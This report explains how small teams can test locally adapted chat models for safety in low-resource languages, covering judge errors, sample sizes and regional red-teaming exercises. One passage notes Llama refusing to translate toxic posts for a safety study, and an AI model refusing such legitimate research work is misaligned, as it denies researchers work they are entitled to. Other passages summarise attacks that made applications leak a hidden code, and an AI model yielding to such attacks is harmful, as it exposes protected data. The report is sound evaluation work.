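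Many Bangla speakers type in Latin letters or mix in English, and *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that PolyGuard and CultureGuard do not directly study such text. *BanglaShield* (2026) offers a classifier for Bangla in native script, Latin letters and mixed form. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard meant to avoid a different error, in which a prompt is more likely to be labeled unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script. Both classifiers label only prompts, so neither can score a chatbot's answers.

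### Chat models as judges

A chat model can judge any language it understands, without special training. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on answers in English and Indian languages. The average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to spot large differences between models, but not small ones.

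Smaller judges can fail badly in low-resource languages. In SEA-SafeguardBench, Llama-3.1 8B had an F1 of 76.3 on English answers and 27.3 on Burmese ones. Gemma 3 27B scored about 73 in both languages, but it wrongly flagged around 46% of harmless answers in each. Telling judges to consider local norms raised scores on taboo prompts in Southeast Asian languages by 7.3 points for SEA-LION, which has regional training, but slightly lowered them for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

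Researchers often don't check their judges in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used chat models as judges, on safety and other tasks. Ten used only GPT models. Twenty-three compared their judges with human or reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight made no such comparison, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages. The survey also cites a study of 25 languages in which judges' verdicts were inconsistent across languages (average kappa of about 0.3), especially in low-resource ones.

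### Translating first

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) tests translation as a way to detect toxic online posts in 17 languages. For 16 of them, it compares English classifiers run on translated posts with ready-made classifiers run on the originals. The best translation-based method performed better in 13 of the 16. In the seven languages that had a classifier trained on the same kind of posts, translation performed better in only three.

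Translation helped less in languages with less web text and poorer translation, where teams most need help. Llama-3.1 8B still judged translated posts better than the originals in six of seven lower-resource languages. An ordinary English toxicity classifier, also run on translations, outperformed Llama in six of the seven. People wrote these posts, and a chatbot's polite but dangerous instructions might be harder for a toxicity classifier to catch.

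Llama also refused to translate some of the toxic posts. In a safety test, such refusals could leave the worst answers uncounted. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but it could make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource ones.

Even a complete translation can lose what made the original text harmful. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) warns that toxicity may disappear when it is implicit or depends on context. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work showing that harms which combine several elements often change meaning in translation. Translation also hides whether the model answered in the right language, so a team should record this before translating.

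### How a judge's errors distort the result

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain, the rate a judge reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

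Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95, roughly like LlamaGuard-3 8B on Burmese answers. Before fine-tuning, 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and afterwards 30% are:

| | True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| After | 30% | 15% | 3.5% | 18.5% |

A 20-point rise appears as a nine-point rise. Before fine-tuning, the judge's overall rate looks accurate because its misses and false alarms almost cancel out. A team that checked only that rate would find nothing wrong with the judge, and would then miss more than half of the rise after fine-tuning.

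The errors can also make equal rates of harmful answers look different. If a model gave harmful answers to 30% of prompts in both English and Burmese, the sensitivities implied by LlamaGuard's scores would give observed rates of about 27% in English and 18% in Burmese, so the model would look safer in Burmese. Similarly, if fine-tuning made a model's harmful answers more fluent and therefore easier for the judge to recognise, the observed rate would rise even if the true rate stayed the same.

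### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fine-tuned model, this gives (0.185 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.135 ÷ 0.45 = 30%. To estimate the two error rates, native speakers label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs to include answers the judge did not flag, because otherwise it would leave out the harmful answers the judge missed.

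Suppose the sample contains 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, and the judge scores 1,000 answers from each version of the model. With the method that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful answers is about 2–17% before fine-tuning and 21–38% after. The team can conclude that the model became less safe but can't tell exactly by how much. Finding 200 harmful answers may also take a lot of labelling when only one answer in ten is harmful.

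With a judge this weak, the team would do better using the human labels directly. If native speakers labelled 200 random answers from each version, the intervals would be about 6–14% and 24–36%, narrower than those from the corrected judge with the same number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 0.85, or about 0.93 when only 10% of answers are harmful. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

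The correction becomes unstable as Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) approaches zero. At zero, the judge flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the true rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with a confidence interval. If that interval comes close to zero, the corrected rate is too unstable to rely on. A negative corrected rate is another warning sign, though a slightly negative rate can arise by chance.

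A judge's errors can differ between models, so errors measured on one model may not apply to another. On English biology questions, one of Fiedler's judges had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one case, using the same correction for both models ranked them in the wrong order with confidence. The judge's errors could also differ between the original and fine-tuned versions of a chatbot, particularly if language training changed how fluent the answers are. A team that wants to correct both rates therefore needs human labels for answers from both versions.

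## What test can a small team run before deployment?

A small team can run a useful safety test with a few hundred prompts, about 150 hours of native speakers' time and very little computing. With 440 harmful prompts, the test can detect a rise of about five percentage points in harmful answers, but it can't prove that dangerous answers never occur.

In this invented example, a five-person team fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter chat model to answer health questions in a language with three million speakers. Three of the team members speak the language, and many of their users mix it with English. The team follows the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), free guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

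### Choosing the harms and writing the prompts

IMDA suggests starting with how people will use the service and which failures would matter. With a local clinician, the team picks five harms to test for: encouraging self-harm, dangerous use of medicines, delay in an emergency, harmful local remedies, and contempt for people with stigmatised illnesses.

IMDA recommends at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. The native speakers write 40 harmful prompts for each harm, 200 in all, in words that patients would use. Larger projects have also found realistic prompts important. When an outside firm tested the chatbot of Singapore's public health technology agency with about 500 standard prompts and 700 adversarial ones, it found that machine-written prompts alone were not enough. Taraaz's smaller *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) tests chatbots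 on migration and asylum with 120 prompts written by experts.

The team adds 240 public prompts, which may reveal lost refusals on subjects it didn't think of. It takes 140 from SORRY-Bench by choosing 14 of the 44 topics. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) encourages users to select the topics that concern them. The other 100 are the suicide and self-harm prompts from AILuminate, a public test by the industry group MLCommons.

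Translation software drafts these prompts, and a native speaker corrects every one. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 benchmarks, describes one project in which 71% of the Bengali translations contained errors. A process that included human correction cut this to 12%.

Each of the 200 harmful prompts written by native speakers also gets a harmless near-match. For a prompt about misusing a painkiller, the near-match might be a parent asking how much of it would be dangerous for a toddler. For a health service, refusing to answer that parent also counts as a failure. XSTest offers ready-made prompts of this kind, but IMDA warns that a specialised service may rightly decline many of them as off topic. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured such over-refusal.

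The finished set looks like this:

| Prompts | English | Local language | Mixed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from public sets | 240 | 240 | 50 |
| Harmful, by native speakers | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless near-matches | 200 | 200 | 50 |

The team has to write the mixed-speech prompts itself, because 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks cover only the standard form of a language. The English versions of the prompts help the team find the cause of a failure. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) reports expert advice to test cultural acceptability in a familiar language first and multilingual performance separately. If the model recommends a poisonous local remedy in both English and the local language, it probably lacks local knowledge. If it does so only in the local language, the weakness is more likely in how it handles that language.

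### Free prompt sets and software

Several free prompt sets exist, but few cover low-resource languages. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks Mustafa and Wu reviewed focus on them. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing.

| Prompt set | Contents | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful prompts | English, Chinese, French, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil |
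| Multilingual SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful prompts, checked by native speakers | Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | 21,640 harmful and harmless items | English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese |
| MHRE | 120 prompts on migration and asylum | Arabic, Farsi, Pashto, Sorani Kurdish |

A team working in Marathi or Burmese can save many hours of translation by using the multilingual version of SORRY-Bench (Hawkins and colleagues) or SEA-SafeguardBench (Tasawong and colleagues), but it should read the licences first. SORRY-Bench allows commercial use but forbids sharing the data, so a team should ask before publishing its own translation. MHRE's licence excludes commercial use.

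Two free programs can send prompts to a model and record the answers. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, suits teams that write Python. Project Moonshot, from Singapore, also has a visual interface. Both can run the team's own prompts in any language.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the 100 AILuminate prompts on self-harm and 25 on medical advice among Moonshot's ready-made tests. The software is free, but these tests send the answers to a judge model through an outside company's service, which requires an account key. The guide lists XSTest and SORRY-Bench as still to come, so a team may have to load them itself. Moonshot summarises each test with a grade from A to E, which is too coarse for comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. For that, the team needs the detailed results for each prompt, and the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based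 App Testing* explains how to download them.

### What a few hundred prompts can detect

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give some in use. If its true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Prompts, all without a harmful answer | True rate could still be as high as |
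|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 140 | 2% |
| 440 | 0.7% |

SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per topic, so a clean result on one topic is weak evidence. The team's 40 handwritten self-harm prompts would also be a weak test by themselves, but adding the 100 from AILuminate brings the total to 140.

Measuring a change takes more prompts, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose harmful answers rise from 10% to 15%. If the two versions' results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise is

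(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

With 100 prompts, the interval runs from about −4 to 14 points, so the model might have become safer. With 440 prompts, it runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the team can conclude that the model became less safe.

The team can do better by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder to refuse than others, and a hard prompt tends to defeat both versions. Pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. These are invented results for the 440 harmful prompts in the local language:

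| | Harmful after training | Not harmful after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful before training** | 35 | 9 |
| **Not harmful before training** | 31 | 365 |

The rates are still 10% (44 prompts) and 15% (66 prompts). But only the 40 prompts on which the versions differ carry information about the change. Write b for the 31 that became harmful and c for the 9 that stopped being harmful. The interval is then

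(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n

which gives 2.2 to 7.8 points. If the two versions failed on unrelated prompts, pairing would not narrow the interval at all.

These calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of the harmful requests that matter. Forty prompts written by the same three people will resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than calculated.

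### Setting the limits before the first run

IMDA advises setting the release threshold before testing, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results. It recommends zero tolerance for the most serious harms, including self-harm. For other harms, it suggests checking that the fine-tuned model is at least as safe as the original model.

That comparison is too lenient for many low-resource languages, where the original model may have refused very little. A team should therefore also set an absolute limit. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires 95% safe answers by default, and agencies can change the figure. The invented team writes down these limits:

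- no harmful answers to the 140 self-harm prompts in the local language, in five runs of each
- harmful answers to at most 13 of the 440 harmful prompts in the local language, and to at most 3 of the 100 in mixed speech
- in English, a 95% interval for the rise in harmful answers that stays below five points
- refusals of at most 20 of the 200 harmless prompts in the local language

Thirteen harmful answers out of 440 is 3%, with a 95% interval that extends to about 5%. If the team had allowed 22, or 5%, the true rate could plausibly have been 7%. In the invented results, the adapted model gave 66 harmful answers and failed by a wide margin. The original model gave 44 and would also have failed.

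Even when the overall failure rate is low, a few answers can be very dangerous, so the clinician reads every failure before release. IMDA allows a team to change a limit after testing, but only with evidence and a written reason.

### Running the test and labelling the answers

The team runs both versions with the same system prompt and the settings the service will use. It leaves out filters at this stage because they could hide a drop in the model's own refusals.

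Answers vary by chance, so the team runs every prompt five times. This adds less information than it might seem to. For a single version of the model, the margin of error is

±1.96 × √[(V_prompts + V_runs ÷ k) ÷ n]

where V_prompts is the variation between prompts, V_runs is the variation between runs of the same prompt, and k is the number of runs. At a harmful-answer rate of 10%, the two variations add up to 0.09. If a third of that comes from differences between runs, five runs of 440 prompts narrow the margin only from ±2.8 points to ±2.4. A single run of 600 prompts would do the same.

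Repeating prompts is most useful for the gravest harms. A prompt that draws a harmful answer one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only a 33% chance of passing all five of five runs. If a team can't repeat everything, IMDA suggests repeating a targeted subset, such as prompts that drew borderline answers. Those extra runs help find weak spots, but the team should keep them out of the overall rate because it chose the prompts for being risky.

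An automated judge scores the English answers. A small one may be enough, since *SORRY-Bench* found that specially trained judges with 7 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as much larger models. Judges are much less reliable in low-resource languages, so the team relies on its speakers to score those answers.

Two speakers independently label each sampled answer as a refusal, a safe answer, a harmful answer or incoherent. The answers are in random order, and the speakers don't know which version produced them. Their sample contains:

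- one answer per version to each local-language prompt (1,280 answers)
- one answer per version to each mixed-speech prompt (300)
- the adapted model's four further answers to each self-harm prompt in the local language (560)

The speakers discuss their disagreements, and the clinician decides the medical ones. The team also records how often the speakers disagree, since frequent disagreement means the definition of harm is unclear. Reading hundreds of answers about self-harm is distressing. IMDA recommends limiting the time people spend on such material and giving them support.

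### Hours and money

The main resource the test requires is native speakers' time. The times per item below are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own measurements after a trial of 20 or 30 items.

| Task | Items | Time per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translated public prompts | 240 | 3 minutes | 12 |
| Write harmful prompts and near-matches | 400 | 5 minutes | 33 |
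| Translate those into English | 400 | 2 minutes | 13 |
| Rewrite prompts in mixed speech | 150 | 2 minutes | 5 |
| Label answers | 2,140 | 1 minute for each of two speakers | 71 |
| Settle disagreements (10% of answers) | 214 | 2 minutes for each of two speakers | 14 |

The work takes about 150 hours in total, or 50 for each of the team's three speakers. Mustafa and Wu report that one project covering 28 languages paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. At those rates, hiring people for all of the work would cost roughly $2,800 to $8,100.

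Computing costs far less. The test produces 14,300 answers. Assuming each is 500 tokens long and a graphics card generates 500 tokens a second by handling many prompts at once, generating them takes about four hours. Renting the card at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $8, and the automated judge for the English answers would add a few dollars.

A team that can't spare 150 hours could use 100 harmful prompts. This smaller test would miss a rise from 10% to 15% but would probably detect one from 10% to 30%. Without pairing, the confidence interval for the larger rise is about 9 to 31 points. Some observed losses are larger than that rise, such as Gemma-3-1B's after Portuguese training.

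### Risks that remain after a pass

The test measures how the model responds to harmful requests, not whether its ordinary health advice is correct. The team needs a separate accuracy test for that, with answers the clinician has approved. A confident answer with the wrong dose could hurt more people than a failure to refuse a harmful request. IMDA describes a model that interpreted "collateral" in "collateral ligament" as a financial term, which made all of its later analysis of a medical report wrong.

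The result also doesn't predict how often users will see harmful answers, because that depends on what they ask. For example, if the service receives 100,000 messages a month, 500 of them are harmful requests, and the model answers 3% of those harmfully, users will see 15 harmful answers a month even though the model passed the test.

Each test prompt is also a single message, while real users hold conversations. In the test of Singapore's health chatbot, longer exchanges revealed misinformation that built up gradually. Organised red-teaming is better at finding such problems, as well as harms that nobody on the team thought of.

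Three speakers can't represent all three million, and even large projects struggle to recruit a representative group. Mustafa and Wu describe an Arabic benchmark created by 110 native speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of the speakers came from one country. The hypothetical team could ask people from other regions and age groups to write some of the prompts.

### If the model fails

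IMDA recommends reading the failures before changing anything, because a faulty judge or a badly translated prompt can produce a bad score. If the failures are real, their pattern suggests a remedy.

If most failures concern a few subjects, the service can stop answering questions about them. It could reply to any mention of self-harm with a fixed message and a helpline number, and limit other answers to material the clinician has approved. This is usually the quickest remedy, but it works only if the service recognises the subject in the local language, so the team has to test that too.

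The team can add a filter to block harmful prompts or answers, but it may barely work in the local language. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9 in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3 in Tamil. Filters can also block harmless prompts. In another study they cite, filters that reject statistically unusual text blocked 87.1% of harmless prompts in Bengali and 97.9% of those in mixed languages. The team should therefore run both the harmful and the harmless prompts through the complete service.

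If refusals have weakened across many subjects, the team can merge the original chat model back in, or add safety examples to the training data and retrain. It must keep the test prompts out of that data, or the model may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer on others.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model will pass by chance. A model that gives harmful answers to 2% of self-harm prompts has about a 6% chance of giving none in a single run of 140 prompts. If the team tested five such models and their results were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one passed. Keeping some prompts unused until the final check reduces this problem.

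Switching to another upstream model is the most expensive remedy, because the team has to repeat the language training. The team is less likely to need to switch if it tests two or three candidates before training any of them. The prompts are the same for each model, so each extra candidate adds only computing and labelling.

Any of these changes calls for a new test. According to IMDA, so does a new system prompt or an important new feature. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after significant changes and using a smaller selection for routine reviews. A full retest of the invented service could reuse the prompts and the original model's labels, so it would take about 54 hours.

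## Can regional red-teaming exercises share the work of testing?

Regional exercises can supply prompts, harm categories and methods that each team would otherwise produce alone. They can't replace a test of the team's own model, because the model's answers depend on how the team trained it. In red-teaming, people try to find a model's harmful behaviour so that its developers can fix it. Singapore's government has organised two such exercises across Asia, and a network of government AI institutes has run a joint safety test in ten languages.

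### Stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's IMDA ran the first exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. Partner institutes from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam took part. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore, and 308 people from seven countries later joined online. They tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and a 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION v3, without knowing which was which.

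The participants were looking for cultural stereotypes, so the results don't measure refusals of dangerous requests. They wrote as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. Before the exercise, experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that most concerned them. The Indian experts put caste first, although it isn't among the nine categories of the American bias test that IMDA started from.

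Participants flagged answers that they considered biased, and trained annotators accepted or rejected each one. These are the results of the in-person event:

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers | 829 | 1,380 |
| Confirmed by annotators | 408 | 927 |
| Share confirmed | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA treats the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker in regional languages. But the percentages leave out answers that nobody flagged, so they measure how often annotators agreed with the participants, not how often the models gave biased answers. Staff linked to IMDA scored the English answers, while an annotator from each country scored the answers in that country's language. If the national annotators were less strict about what counted as proof of bias, the gap could appear even if the models behaved the same way in every language. Participants may also have written more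 effective prompts in their own languages, as IMDA acknowledges.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators struggled to finish in time and disliked choosing between "harmful" and "not harmful". In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as narrow, but many Indians look for a partner from their own region.

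### A second challenge, with fewer judgement calls

In January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries took part in a second challenge. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined for the first time, adding Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino. Participants tried, in English and in a regional language, to make seven simulated applications reveal a hidden code (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026).

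Software can check whether a code is correct, so nobody had to decide what counted as harm. This removes the main bottleneck of the 2024 challenge, but it works only for failures with a definite answer, such as a data leak, and would not work for bad health advice.

IMDA sorted the attacks into four types. For two of them, attempts succeeded more often in regional languages than in English (59% compared with 48%, and 53% compared with 22%). For the third, the rates were almost equal, and for the fourth, attempts succeeded more often in English than in regional languages (38% compared with 26%). The same people attacked the same applications in both languages within three hours, so practice may have affected the rates.

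Vietnamese participants quickly found an approach that worked in their language, but it was much less effective against applications in other regional languages, such as Malay. Developers working in Khmer or Lao therefore can't rely on test results from other languages in the region.

The applications ran on either SEA-LION v4 or Gemma 3, the model SEA-LION v4 was built on. Comparing the two could have shown whether regional training made leaks more likely, but IMDA assigned only one of the models to each country and averaged the regional rates over all countries. The published rates therefore don't separate the effect of the model from that of the language.

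### A joint test by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its pilot exercise in November 2024 used public tests of ability. Singapore's AI safety institute says these tests covered mathematics, reading and performance in fourteen languages. The next exercise, in February 2025, tested safety.

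Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how the institutes divided the work. The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated these or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and wrote the annotation guide. Each institute then labelled the replies in one to three languages.

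Annotators found an average of 85.1% of replies acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Scores for most languages were slightly lower than for English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Vij and colleagues identify them only as Model A and Model B, so a Kenyan team choosing a model to adapt can't tell which one did better.

#### When the automated judge disagreed

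The institutes also compared an automated judge with their annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than about 5% in Kiswahili, Malay, Cantonese and English. These are the detailed results for 400 Japanese prompts:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable replies that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
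| Acceptable replies that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

For Model 2, the judge and the humans disagreed about acceptability on 19 of 400 replies (just under 5%), but those 19 were nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable replies. Because most replies are harmless, a judge can miss most of the harmful ones and still have a low disagreement rate. Across the exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content.

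True disagreement may be higher than these figures. Japan's team notes that annotators may have been drawn towards the judge's view because they could see its verdicts and which model had written each reply. The team recommends hiding both in future.

Vij and colleagues also advise rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, and labelling garbled or off-topic replies separately. For one model, 62% of the replies to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. Kenya's annotators found Kiswahili replies that repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

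A well-translated prompt can mean something different in another country. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem, but Canadian copyright in his work had expired in 2016, so the request involved no infringement there. Labels made for one group of speakers may therefore be wrong for people who speak the same language but live under different laws.

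#### Since the joint test

The network's third exercise, described by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, concerned AI agents. The network then met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out red-teaming and refusal testing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions further work on agents but no new multilingual round.

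### A benchmark that everyone can use

A shared benchmark could let teams test their own models with the same prompts and scoring. AILuminate, from MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Half are public, for practice, and half are private, for official tests. Keeping the official prompts private matters because developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident.

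A local deployer could inherit this problem if the upstream developer trained on a public prompt set, because the derivative model may refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones. The translated prompts from the joint test are also public, on Moonshot. NAAIMES recommends keeping some questions or answers private, but a small team then has to ask the organiser to test its model.

MLCommons has been slow to add languages to AILuminate. In February 2025, it said Chinese and Hindi versions would follow later that year. By June 2026, English and French were available, Chinese was partly ready and Hindi was still in development, although MLCommons had already chosen an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write Hindi prompts. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research on Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, with more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. Native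 speakers check the prompts for local relevance.

A model could also get a good grade in a low-resource language despite often giving harmful replies. MLCommons grades a model by comparing its rate of harmful replies with that of a reference system, and "Good" covers anything from half to one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference system gave harmful replies to 20% of prompts in some language, a model that did so for 30% would still be "Good". A team using such a scale should ask for the percentage of harmful replies as well as the grade.

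### How much work a local team could save

In the health chatbot example from the previous section, the team would have saved 63 of its roughly 150 hours if a shared project had supplied every prompt in the right language. The team spent the rest labelling answers and settling disagreements, which it could only do after its own model had produced the answers.

Existing public test sets would save less, because they can't cover every local service. A team working in Kiswahili could use the joint test's prompts on crime and privacy but would still have to write its own about medicines. Teams in Southeast Asia have more to choose from. Besides SEA-SafeguardBench, they could use the test set from *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025), which was built for Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Aya red-teaming prompts add several languages from other regions.

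Harm categories and annotation guides are easier to reuse. IMDA published its instructions for participants and annotators, and the lists of stereotypes that each country's experts drew up. A team could adapt these in an afternoon. Several teams working in the same language could also share trained annotators, which would help most where few people have done this work.

If organisers release their labelled answers, a team could also save time by running its automated judge on them to check whether the judge is too inaccurate to use in that language. A good result would be less informative, because a judge's accuracy can vary between models, as it did in the Japanese test.

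Safety results transfer worst from one model to another. The institutes tested Gemma 2 in early 2025, and less than a year later Singapore's second challenge was using Gemma 3. A local team that fine-tunes either model changes it further. Both Singapore challenges included a derivative model, SEA-LION, but it is a well-known product of Singapore's national programme. A university's Twi or Tajik model is unlikely to get the same attention unless its developers can submit it themselves. MLCommons accepts requests to test outside systems, though its published results cover only English and French.

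### Who does the work, and whose languages it covers

Most of the cost is skilled labour. Checking 6,000 translations at three minutes each, the time assumed for the health chatbot, would take 300 hours and cost about $5,700 to $16,200 at the professional rates used in that example. Labelling two models' replies to all 699 prompts, at a minute per reply, would take one person another 23 hours per language. These figures are estimates, not the organisers' accounts, and they leave out travel, software and coordination.

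Government institutes supplied much of this labour in the joint test, so coverage depends on which governments have an institute and which languages its staff speak. At MLCommons, people from Microsoft and Google lead the multilingual research, so these companies are helping to design a benchmark that may be used to grade their own models. They have the money and expertise to do it, but outside partners and native-speaker checks are important safeguards.

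Kiswahili is the only African language in these exercises. Kenya is the network's only African member, and no members come from Latin America or the Arab world. The exercises cover more South Asian languages, with Hindi in both Singapore challenges, Tamil in the online part of the 2024 challenge and Telugu in the joint test. IMDA reported in 2025 that IndiaAI, a government initiative, was considering a similar exercise in Indian languages beyond Hindi.

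Participants may also differ from the people who will use a local model. Japan's six participants in 2024 came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). For the 2026 challenge, each partner institute nominated five people, who had to be proficient in both English and their regional language because they tested the applications in both. This requirement excluded people who speak only the regional language, even though they depend most on a model that works safely in it.

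## How much extra risk do small locally adapted models create?

Small locally adapted models add very little risk of misuse by skilled people, who can already download stronger models that seldom refuse. They could make fraud and propaganda cheaper in languages that other models write badly. The largest risk is accidental harm to ordinary users, such as wrong medical advice. Whether a local model raises or lowers that risk depends on what its users would otherwise use.

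| Kind of harm | What to compare the local model with | Likely extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse by skilled people | Stronger open-weight models | Very small |
| Fraud, incitement or disinformation in the local language | Human writers, hosted models, larger open-weight models | Small where other models are fluent, larger where they aren't |
| Accidental harm to ordinary users | A hosted model, a nurse, a web search or nothing | Anything from a reduction to a serious increase |

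### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. For scam messages in Hausa, the steps would be:

1. Identify the threat: who would send the messages, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how common such scams are without the model.
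3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Look for evidence that the model makes the scams cheaper, more convincing or more numerous.
5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt, for instance through a better Hausa filter.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier misuse studies and found that six had left this analysis incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

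The researchers also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Fine-tuning let an open image model depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned version, people without technical skills could use it. The danger came from an ability the original model lacked. For a language model adapted by a local team, the new ability is fluent writing in the local language.

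The framework covers only deliberate misuse. Accidental harm needs a different comparison, because someone who wants to cause harm looks for the most useful model available, while a patient uses whichever model the clinic offers.

### Deliberate misuse by skilled people

Anyone can download the original weights, and a skilled person can remove their safeguards, so a derivative model helps a skilled attacker only if it can do something the original can't. Further training seldom makes a model more capable overall, and the public derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had become less capable.

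Attackers also have better options than small locally adapted models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, by the nonprofit SaferAI. The model refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks and was only a few months behind leading closed models in ability. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyberattack test on it.

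The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

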